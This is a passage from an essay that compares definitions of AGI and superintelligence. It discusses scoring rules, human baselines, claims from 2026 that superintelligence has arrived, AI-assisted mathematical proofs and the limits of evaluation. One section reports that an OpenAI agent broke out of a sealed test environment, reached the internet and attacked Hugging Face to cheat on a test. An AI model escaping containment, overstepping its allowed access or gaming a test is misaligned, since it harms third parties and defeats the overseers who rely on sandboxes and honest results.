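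Chojecki also proves that a level 3 system, or "baby AGI", will reach level 5 in finite time under certain conditions. One condition is that every margin below the threshold keeps rising at no less than some fixed rate. Others guarantee that self-improvement speeds up and that the remaining scores keep rising. Given these conditions, the proof needs little more than calculus. The dispute over an intelligence explosion is about whether real systems satisfy them.

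### A scale that stops at the human level

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures a lower threshold than superintelligence and shows how much easier this is. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century, and the paper takes its ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts those abilities into groups. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum score of 100.

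| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI has replaced both models since then, so the totals of 27 and 57 per cent are out of date, but the breakdown of scores is still useful. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories. The memory tests check, for example, whether a system remembers a story or a user's corrections in a later session. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this deficit to amnesia. They point out that developers can partly hide the problem by giving a model a very long text to work from, but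 argue that this does not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

The total depends on how the scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues add them, so perfect scores in nine domains and a zero in the tenth would give 90 per cent. They warn that this could be misleading and recommend publishing the full profile of scores. Chojecki uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. By that method, GPT-5's total on these ten domains would be 0 instead of 57.

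This scale cannot measure superintelligence, because each domain stops at 10. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that solves famous open problems cannot score higher there. Hendrycks and colleagues list superintelligence as a separate concept, but they repeat Bostrom's wording for it and give it no score.

The baseline is also more demanding than it sounds. The team explains that a score of 100 means mastery of everything tested and that a college degree would not be enough, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of AGI. But the team deliberately excludes the combined knowledge of all well-educated people from the baseline. A system therefore does not have to be an expert in everything, whereas it would under the remark by Genewein and colleagues about expert-level systems.

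### Which people, with which tools?

*Universal Intelligence* is the only one of the five proposals that does without a human baseline. The other four use four different ones:

| Proposal | Who the machine has to match or beat | What could move the line |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | Every individual | A more talented person, or better tools |
| Genewein and colleagues | The best large group, with ten years and 2010 technology | Nothing, except new guesses about what the group could have done |
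| Chojecki | Expert teams, or the best existing automated systems | Better experts, better machines or a longer list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One highly proficient, well-educated adult | Changes in what educated people know |

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" has no fixed meaning, since people differ in education, culture, life history and access to tools. Choosing a representative person would not solve the problem, because human abilities suit a narrow range of circumstances and are not general in any formal sense. The paper calls the comparison with humans "sociological" and considers it unfit for a theoretical definition.

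This criticism holds for the unqualified phrase, but less so for a baseline that specifies the people, time and tools. Patients also vary, but doctors can compare new drugs with existing treatments by describing the comparison group. The result applies to that group, and people can disagree about whether it was the right one.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes dropping the human reference point and measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns new tasks, including tasks outside the human domain. Such a score does not change when people get better tools, and it would expose a system that only repeats what it absorbed in training. But the proposal covers "important" tasks, which somebody has to choose. Calling a learning speed "superhuman", as the proposal's name does, also still requires a comparison with how fast people learn.

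A human baseline can be either fixed or current. If it is fixed at the experts of 2010, a system that passes the test will not fail it later because people have bought better computers. But a fixed baseline becomes less useful every year. By 2040, few people will care whether a machine can beat a research field that had no modern AI, and many will want to know whether it can work without the researchers of their own time. A current baseline answers that question, but those researchers will be using AI, perhaps including the system being tested.

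## Is today's AI already superintelligent?

Today's AI does not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because people still outperform it at some kinds of intellectual work. But in 2026 it solved mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve, and several prominent people announced that superintelligence or the singularity had arrived. They did not all mean the same thing, and few said which people a machine would have to outperform.

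### The claims of arrival

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the take-off had started. Nothing can return from beyond a black hole's event horizon, so he seems to have meant that the process was irreversible. In the same post he described superintelligence as something people were close to building, so he was not claiming that it already existed. He went further on 25 July 2026, when he said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

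A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agent reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to try to cheat on the test. Elon Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about this and other recent advances.

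Altman and Musk were describing an event, whereas two claims from earlier in the year were about AI's ability. A comment in the journal Nature argued that AI had reached human-level intelligence, which would make it AGI. A reader of Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, summarised this as a claim that AGI is already here if people are "loose enough" about the human level. In March, Smith himself went further, claiming that "AI, as it exists today, is already superintelligent."

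The most emphatic statements came on 22 November, two days after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Musk wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (reproduced in *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé*, on the Dutch blog GeenStijl). Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, wrote only that "superintelligence is arriving". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang thought models were clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

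Wang also had a much more powerful system in mind. He worried about a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He and Musk were reacting to the same proof on the same day, but Musk took it as the arrival of superintelligence, while Wang took it as a warning.

### Noah Smith's argument

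Smith's essay, which Asia Times republished, makes the fullest case that superintelligence already exists. He argues as follows:

1. Computers overtook people at calculation and memory decades ago. People did not call this intelligence, because the machines were so narrow.
2. Language models have since added what computers lacked, which is roughly human-level language, pattern recognition and handling of concepts.
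3. A single system now has both sets of abilities, so it can do mental work that no person can. It can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and extract many of its main conclusions, be an expert in every subject at once, and work without rest.
4. Weak spots do not disqualify it, because humans have them too. Smith writes that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and that his rabbit distinguishes sounds better than he does, yet nobody concludes that humans are not truly intelligent.
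5. Humans took over the planet without beating other animals at everything, so AI would not need to beat humans at everything to do the same.

On this view, computers had covered most of the distance to superhuman intelligence before 2022, and language models were only the "last mile."

Smith compares today's AI to the machines in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. The android Data and the ship's computer are about as good as people at taste, judgment, intuition and conversation, but far better at mathematics and scientific modelling. Smith suspects that real AI may stay like this, because people may already be close to the theoretical maximum at drawing patterns from sparse data, and no machine could then be much better at it. He writes that the mathematician Terence Tao sounds superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but like "a fairly smart normal dude" when he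 talks about where to get lunch.

One of Smith's readers remembered the series differently, with the ship's computer mostly running the replicator and telling the crew where people are. It gives no other advice and takes no part in meetings, and humans handle the battles. If the comparison is good, a machine can be far better than people at calculation while people still make nearly all the decisions.

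Smith is right that AI can do mental work no person can, but computers could already do that in 2021. He argues that today's AI is different because it also has human-level language and judgment. If its judgment is well below human level in important fields, it is closer to those earlier computers than he suggests.

The comparison with chimpanzees supports his argument more than it may seem to, because Bostrom used the gap between people and chimpanzees to illustrate quality superintelligence and presumably did not think that people losing to chimpanzees at a memory game would close it. But weaknesses relative to other animals, such as hearing less well than rabbits, rarely stop people from doing anything important.

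AI's weaknesses are more serious. Smith bets that AI could take control of the Earth today if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated AI supply chain. It has none of these yet. His point about dominance is therefore a reason to worry about the next few years, but it does little to show that superintelligence exists now.

### The mathematical results

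Smith's main evidence from mathematics was AI's progress on the Erdős problems, more than a thousand conjectures by Paul Erdős. When he wrote his essay, AI tools had helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column since the previous October. Most of this help was a kind of literature search, but in at least two cases a model had constructed an original proof with little human input.

By the autumn, AI was solving much harder problems. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, his field had progressed more in 24 hours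 than in the previous three decades. He added that the AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given. That is not a low success rate for open problems, which people have also failed to solve.

**The Riemann hypothesis**, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how closely the prime numbers follow a smooth formula. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from the formula's estimate by at most about √x log x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000.

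Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

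*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a letter in which Alpöge described how he and Anthropic's model Claude had divided the work. Alpöge set the first task, which was to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified "toy" setting. He then found the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "began to leave me in awe" and "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument chains together operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that the chain should be √X long for a sum of length X, which Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". A sum with a million terms, for example, would need a chain of a thousand lifts.

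The work took about six weeks. His timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and reaches the generalised form of the hypothesis on 16 November. Some of what he built on probably came from another company's AI.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the human contribution was decisive. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. The second point is too strong, because human mathematicians undoubtedly have general intelligence and also need each other's ideas, but it is a fair objection to Musk. The proof shows what Claude and an exceptional mathematician can do together, but it is hard to tell from one success how much less Claude would have achieved with an ordinary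 mathematician or alone.

Marcus also complained that the proof, at 250,000 pages, was not elegant. Within a week, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

The **Exponential Time Hypothesis** concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a row of switches can be set to obey every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, which means the number of steps grows exponentially with n.

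OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, its model had found an algorithm whose running time is roughly

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn), however small c is. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction equals 1 when n is 65,536 and is still one half when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could hold. The discovery matters a great deal to theorists, who had based many other results on the hypothesis, but it will not help with practical problems such as scheduling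 a factory.

AI seems to have done more of this work by itself. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. People had posed the question, and they did much of their other work after the discovery. According to the Chinese science reporter 许 (*OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, 2026), OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead efforts to understand and check its result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication. Within two days of the announcement, two other computer scientists had posted simpler proofs.

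### A canary, or another Deep Blue?

Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026.

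Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". People had singled out the problem beforehand, he wrote, so its proof could not be explained, as earlier results might be, by AI solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He compared the proof to a company's announcement that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but comes from a process that could produce one.

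Choosing a test in advance prevents people from changing it afterwards, but does not make it a good test. People had also chosen chess in advance, and Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory in 1997, which did not generalise to much else. In a scenario from Bostrom's 2014 book, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing material to do it. The real proof required far less computing material, so it may also have required far less intelligence than people had assumed.

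Deep Blue could only play chess, so it is not a close match for Claude. Marcus's argument about checking is better. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people had built over several years. When a program can tell a right proof from a wrong one, an AI system can fail a thousand times and keep the one attempt that works. Medicine and business have no such program. Williams says AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

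Judging research proposals is another task without an automatic checker, and AI is bad at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, so even the best model's result was hard to distinguish from chance. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. They scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scored below it.

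The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, so frequent disagreement could mean that a model's judgment is much better than theirs or much worse. But nobody has shown that the models' choices led to better research, and a superior judge would be unlikely to agree with experts only as often as guessing would. The result is a problem for Smith, whose argument depends on AI's judgment being roughly as good as a person's.

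### Does superintelligence have to be general?

Several of Smith's readers accepted most of his facts but objected to his use of the word "superintelligence". One wrote that it normally means a general intelligence more powerful than a human's, not a jagged system that is well below human level at many common-sense tasks.

The same reader suggested why people had expected AI's abilities to advance together. Computer scientists call 3-SAT "NP-complete", which means that an efficient method for solving it would also give an efficient method for a huge class of other problems. Many people seem to assume that intelligence works the same way, so a machine that can do one very hard thing could do all the others. The reader thinks this is false. Results from late 2026 are good evidence for that view, since models from the same companies helped to settle century-old questions in mathematics but did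 no better than chance at comparing research proposals.

Smith anticipates this objection and replies that superiority at everything is the wrong standard. It may matter most to economists, who want to know whether AI will replace workers or assist them, but he thinks control of the planet requires less. He is right that a system could be dangerous long before it was better than people at everything, but people can call it dangerous without calling it superintelligent. If "superintelligent" already applies to a system that needs an expert to tell it which research is worth doing, people will need another word for the kind of system Bostrom described.

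### Who sets the goals?

University of Sydney researchers Riemer and Peter (2026) argue in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that a singularity requires machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves, and that today's AI does neither.

They point out that a language model doesn't change after its training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the experience. To make a better one, a company needs another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy. They acknowledge that models already help by writing code and generating training data, but only in a process that people start.

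However, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion only requires each machine to design a better successor, and a model could do that without changing while it runs. A better reason to think that no explosion is under way is that people still start and direct each round of design. Wang predicts that this will change as models come to automate all AI research.

Riemer and Peter also argue that AI has no goals of its own. An agent's goal is outside the model, and the surrounding software has to feed it back in at every step. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez much the same about the Hugging Face incident. He said escaping the test environment would be one part of a singularity, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The agent was still pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it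 down.

This is a good objection to Altman and Musk, who were talking about an event in which machines take over from people. It is weaker against Smith, whose claim is about ability, because a machine that could outthink everyone in every field would still be a superintelligence even if it waited for instructions.

One of Smith's readers raised a version of the objection that does concern ability. If AI were superintelligent, the reader asked, why would a scientist who uses it still be working, instead of telling it "go do my job"? Deciding what to attempt, and why, is a large part of many jobs. It is intellectual work that can be done well or badly, so a machine that does it badly falls short in an important domain.

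People still do much of this work. Alpöge chose both the problem and the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. VentureBeat describes a similar case in particle physics, where Nathaniel Craig supplied the strategy for a problem about the Standard Model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work. The article concludes that people still set the agenda but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", though it doesn't define the threshold.

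Riemer and Peter then reject the comparison itself. They argue that humans and machines cannot be ranked on a single scale, so the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute". If they are right, nobody can say that AI is below human level either. Bostrom's wording largely avoids this difficulty because it compares performance one domain at a time.

### The ordinary economy

One might expect a world with superintelligence to look richer, or at least stranger. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter. That growth was at the low end of its range over the past two years. At that rate, output per hour doubles in about 33 years. Robin Hanson's imagined economy doubles every two years, which would require growth of 41 per cent a year. The labour market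 looks fairly normal too. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

Smith argues that superintelligence arrived incrementally. If language models only completed what computers had been doing for decades, they need not have caused a sudden jump. He expects the benefits to come largely through science, where many small results can add up. In one of his examples, researchers connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that tested about 6,000 combinations in each round, while a human researcher might test 20 or 30 in a good month. The cost of producing a protein fell by 40 per cent. But Smith admitted in March that it was not yet clear whether AI was speeding up science as a whole. Scientists were publishing far more, but much of the work seemed low quality.

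Altman had already argued in *The Gentle Singularity* that the change would be gradual and that people would come to treat each new ability as routine.

Software's small share of the economy supports the incremental view. One of Smith's readers put it at only a couple of per cent. If the share is 2 per cent and AI doubles what programmers produce, total output rises by about 2 per cent. Over three years, that adds roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, which would be easy to miss among the usual ups and downs. Pure mathematics is a far smaller part of the economy. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's observation that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better".

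An ordinary economy therefore does not refute Smith, because an ability can exist for years before it has much effect. It is more of a problem for Altman. If the singularity is the period in which superhuman intelligence drives progress, people living in it should be able to point to progress that has sped up. In November, people could point to faster progress in mathematics, but not in the productivity statistics.

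### Vinge's signs and DeepMind's bar

Vernor Vinge's list of symptoms gives a broader picture than any single statistic. By late 2026, some of the signs that he expected to see before a singularity had appeared, mostly in research:

| Vinge's sign | Evidence in late 2026 | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| Automation takes over higher and higher levels of work | AI finds research-level proofs, often with people choosing the problem or approach | Partly |
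| Technological unemployment becomes lasting | US unemployment is 4.0 per cent | No |
| Radical ideas soon become commonplace | Simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis appeared within two days | In mathematics |
| Creative workers can no longer imagine what comes next | Some mathematicians can no longer forecast their own field | Partly |
| Builders of large systems turn to methods closer to biology | Developers train models on data instead of writing out their rules | Yes |
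| The best research organisations have no crippling shortage of scientists | OpenAI put 10,000 agents on one problem, but the Riemann proof still relied on Alpöge | Partly |

Fortnow is one of the mathematicians who can no longer forecast AI's progress. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he wrote that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years, and that he had "given up predicting what AI will prove next". His one exception is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. He believes settling it needs new techniques that AI will not come up with by itself.

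The signs of failure that Vinge described are mostly absent. Demand for better hardware has not weakened. Meta alone expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects this year, largely for AI. Software development has also moved beyond conventional engineering.

Vinge offered these as signs that a singularity is approaching, not as proof that one has happened. They fit Wang's "arriving" better than Musk's "has arrived".

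Google DeepMind's test of whether superintelligence has arrived compares a system with tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and 2010 technology. Nobody can run that test, but mathematics comes closer to a real comparison than most fields. Between 2010 and 2020, mathematicians with technology at least as good as that of 2010 neither proved the Riemann hypothesis nor refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But no group of that size spent the decade on either problem, so a coordinated effort might have done better.

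There is a particular reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis result is evidence of superintelligence. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without using AI. He says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. But if it can be repaired, one person will have come close to a proof by a different route without AI, and tens of thousands of experts might well have found one. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better evidence, because Claude found the core algorithm by itself and specialists had been studying the question since 1999.

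AI may therefore already meet the standard in parts of mathematics, but the best models do not yet match individual experts in the judgment that safety research requires. DeepMind's definition covers virtually all domains, so by that definition superintelligence has not arrived.

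## Could a test settle the question?

A test can settle whether a system meets a stated definition of superintelligence, but not which definition people ought to use. Noah Smith and his readers agreed on most of the facts about AI in early 2026 but still disagreed about whether to call it superintelligent, partly because the word has no sharp boundary. It also covers many abilities, which people can weigh differently, and some of these are hard to judge in a machine that surpasses its judges at them.

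### Heaps and borderline cases

One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. But if that is right, a million grains are not a heap either. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for heap, and usually credit it to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC.

The same puzzle arises for an imaginary row of ten thousand machines that starts with a pocket calculator and ends with a system that outperforms every human team at everything. Each machine is very slightly more capable than the one before. The calculator is not superintelligent and the last machine is, but no single step looks like the arrival of superintelligence.

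The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes the main responses, which would apply to this row as follows:

- According to the epistemic theory, one particular machine is the first superintelligence, but nobody can find out which. The boundary depends on how people use the word, in more ways than anyone could survey.
- Supervaluationists call a sentence true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. It is then true that some machine in the row comes first, but not true of any particular machine that it does.
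- Degree theorists allow a sentence to be partly true. "This machine is superintelligent" might be true to degree 0.2 near the start of the row and 0.9 near the end.
- Contextualists think that the boundary moves with the context. It shifts as a speaker works along the row, so it never falls between the two machines the speaker is comparing.

None of these theories would help a tester find the line, but a vague word can still have clear cases on both sides. Varzi (2003) points out in *Vagueness* that Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, although no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest.

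For the cases in between, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. A better method could settle a relative borderline case. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. No investigation could settle an absolute borderline case, because the word itself leaves the answer open.

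Disputes about superintelligence involve questions of both fact and definition. More testing could settle whether a model diagnoses illnesses better than the best doctors. But a thousand further trials on the same tasks would not settle whether beating the best people at 90 tasks out of 100 amounts to "virtually all". Somebody would have to choose a cutoff, such as 95, much as a law can set the end of childhood at eighteen.

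A good definition should still be simple and useful, and should classify most clear cases as before, so one that made a pocket calculator superintelligent would be bad. People can also give up too early on finding an answer. The encyclopedia's example is where a snake's tail begins, which sounds unanswerable until someone looks for the end of the rib cage.

In *Vagueness*, the philosopher Paul Égré (2026) describes a blurred boundary without setting a single cut-off. His example is the word "tall", with cut-offs that vary around 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. A man of 175 centimetres then has a 16 per cent chance of counting as tall, and a man of 185 has an 84 per cent chance. The word is still informative, because anyone who hears that a man is tall will raise their estimate of his height.

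Height is a single quantity, but Égré notes that "intelligent" also leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them. Two people could agree on every measurement of a machine, and on how high the threshold should be, and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

### One system, six verdicts

A test's result can depend heavily on how the scores are combined. Suppose testers score a system in ten domains, counting the best human in each as 1.0. The system scores 3.0 in eight domains and 0.6 in the other two.

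| Scoring rule | Result | What the rule is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Best domain | 3.0 | Judging the danger from a single ability, such as hacking |
| Average | 2.52 | Estimating total output, if users can give the system mostly work that suits it |
| Geometric mean | About 2.17 | Comparing the general progress of several systems |
| Share of domains led | 80% | Estimating how many fields would prefer the machine to their best expert |
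| Dominance | Fails | Finding out whether people are still better at anything |
| Weakest domain | 0.6 | Predicting performance on a job that needs all ten abilities |

The average is (8 × 3.0 + 2 × 0.6) / 10 = 2.52, and the geometric mean is 3.0^0.8 × 0.6^0.2 ≈ 2.17. An advantage of the geometric mean is that systems keep the same ranking when the human baseline changes. If a new champion doubles the human record in one domain, every system's score there halves, so all their geometric means fall by the same proportion. A ranking by simple averages might change.

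The weakest score matters most for work that can't be divided. A system that runs a drug trial from beginning to end may design the study brilliantly and still fail because it misjudges what patients will tolerate. In the example, if the best humans took over the two weak domains, the whole job would still run only at the human level of 1.0, despite the system's threefold lead elsewhere.

The rules also measure progress differently. Suppose the developer doubles the eight high scores to 6.0. The average rises to 4.92, but the system still fails the dominance test because its weakest score is still 0.6. If the developer instead raises the two low scores to 1.1, the average rises only to 2.62, but the system now beats the best human on every score. The first improvement would therefore look like major progress towards superintelligence to someone who goes by the average, but like no progress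 to someone who uses a dominance definition.

Real scores show the same effect. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averaged the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 in three ways. The simple average was 58 per cent, the geometric mean was 16 per cent, and the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further, was 0. The 16 per cent depends on how the zero that GPT-5 scored for long-term memory storage is handled. That zero would have made the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with a millionth. Using a billionth instead would have cut the result to about 8 per cent.

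Fourati proposes averaging over a range of rules, from the simple average to the harmonic mean, which gives GPT-5 24 per cent. This is a reasonable compromise for someone with no particular purpose, but someone assessing a hacking tool or hiring a replacement for a hospital manager should use the rule that fits that purpose. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio takes this approach to safety. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he thinks AI's jagged abilities make AGI a poor milestone, and he wants scientists to evaluate dangerous capabilities, which AI may already have.

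### Marking work that the judges could not do

Even with an agreed scoring rule, somebody has to mark the answers. Computer-checked proofs largely avoid this problem, because a program can verify each step and nobody has to be as good a mathematician as the author. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that is much less work than following the proof.

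Other work may become too difficult for people to mark. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), Marro, Yu and colleagues call this the "post-comprehension regime", in which people may be unable to write hard enough questions, check the model answers, or tell a difficult question from a badly posed one.

Their solution is to have models look for each other's mistakes. One model writes a question and answers it, and the question is kept only if no other model can show that the answer is wrong or the question faulty. A second model then attempts the question, and the first tries to find an error in its answer. Other models judge the alleged error, and people step in when those judges disagree. A person who couldn't check a fifty-page proof may well be able to check whether a counterexample refutes one step of it.

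Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models on mathematics. The rankings were stable and stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to test a machine more intelligent than themselves. But although a confirmed error shows that an answer is wrong, finding no error doesn't show that it is correct, because it may contain a mistake too subtle for the critics.

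People can also set problems that they could not solve. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, does this by starting from the solution. A sequence that begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" is easy to produce from the rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", but the solver has to find the rule. The difficulty of a problem, in bits, is the smallest possible value of

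ℓ + log₂ τ,

where ℓ is the information needed to state a rule that works, given the sequence so far, and τ is the number of steps needed to apply it. A systematic search takes at most about 2^ℓ × τ steps, so each extra bit of difficulty doubles the work. A rule of 20 bits that takes 1,024 steps has a difficulty of 30 bits, or about a billion steps of searching.

Hernández-Orallo used a fairly small language model to estimate the problems' difficulty, then gave the problems to twelve models. The models did worse on problems with higher estimates (the correlation was −0.79). Even for the strongest model, there was a range of about 190 bits in which the examiner could certify problems beyond that model's ability. Such a test could therefore remain useful well past the human level, but it covers only problems that are hard to solve and easy to verify.

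Taste, strategy and policy advice are mostly hard to test. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that open-ended work often has neither a single right answer nor a rule for checking one, and describes evaluation that relies on people's preferences or on programs trained to imitate them. A minister who cannot tell an excellent plan for pension reform from a good one has to give both the same mark. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) develops this limit on what evaluators can distinguish into a general theory. It cites evidence that scores can change when a different judge marks the same answers, and a finding that AI judges favour candidates whose mistakes resemble their own.

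People can sometimes judge by results when they cannot judge the decisions themselves. A beginner cannot tell which of two grandmasters' moves is better, but can see who wins, and the players can play a thousand games. Pension reform is harder to judge this way because it happens once, its effects take decades to appear, and nobody can see what the other plan would have done.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) shows how hard it is to find a substitute. In this benchmark, AI agents read the research literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what the same scientific communities published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human communities. But a machine with much better taste than the humans would also have scored badly, as it would have in the TASTE study.

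*IdeaTaste* partly dealt with this by asking experts to review proposals without knowing who had written them. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. Since experts can usually recognise a weak idea, that is fairly good evidence that today's models are not producing brilliant ideas that experts fail to appreciate. The same result would be much weaker evidence about a machine whose best ideas were beyond the experts.

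Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains, including many in which people could not readily confirm that a machine was far better than they are. Whatever the machine can do elsewhere, the first convincing demonstrations of superhuman ability will tend to come from mathematics and programming, where results can be checked automatically. But AI may really be best at the things that are easiest to check, because automatic checking also helps developers train models.

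### How good are the definitions?

If no test can choose between definitions, people can at least compare how well each would work as a public standard. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a framework for this called DAF-AGI, published in June 2026. It deals with AGI, but its questions apply equally well to superintelligence. Five criteria receive a rating of high, partial or low:

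- **Test:** Does the definition specify a test on whose outcome competent people would agree?
- **Breadth:** Does it require ability across different domains, chosen before anyone sees the results, or on tasks the system has not prepared for?
- **Autonomy:** Does it state whether a system has to set its own goals? Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Standard:** Does it specify which people, or what fixed level, the system has to match?
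- **Stability:** Does the rule keep its meaning over time, with a record of any changes?

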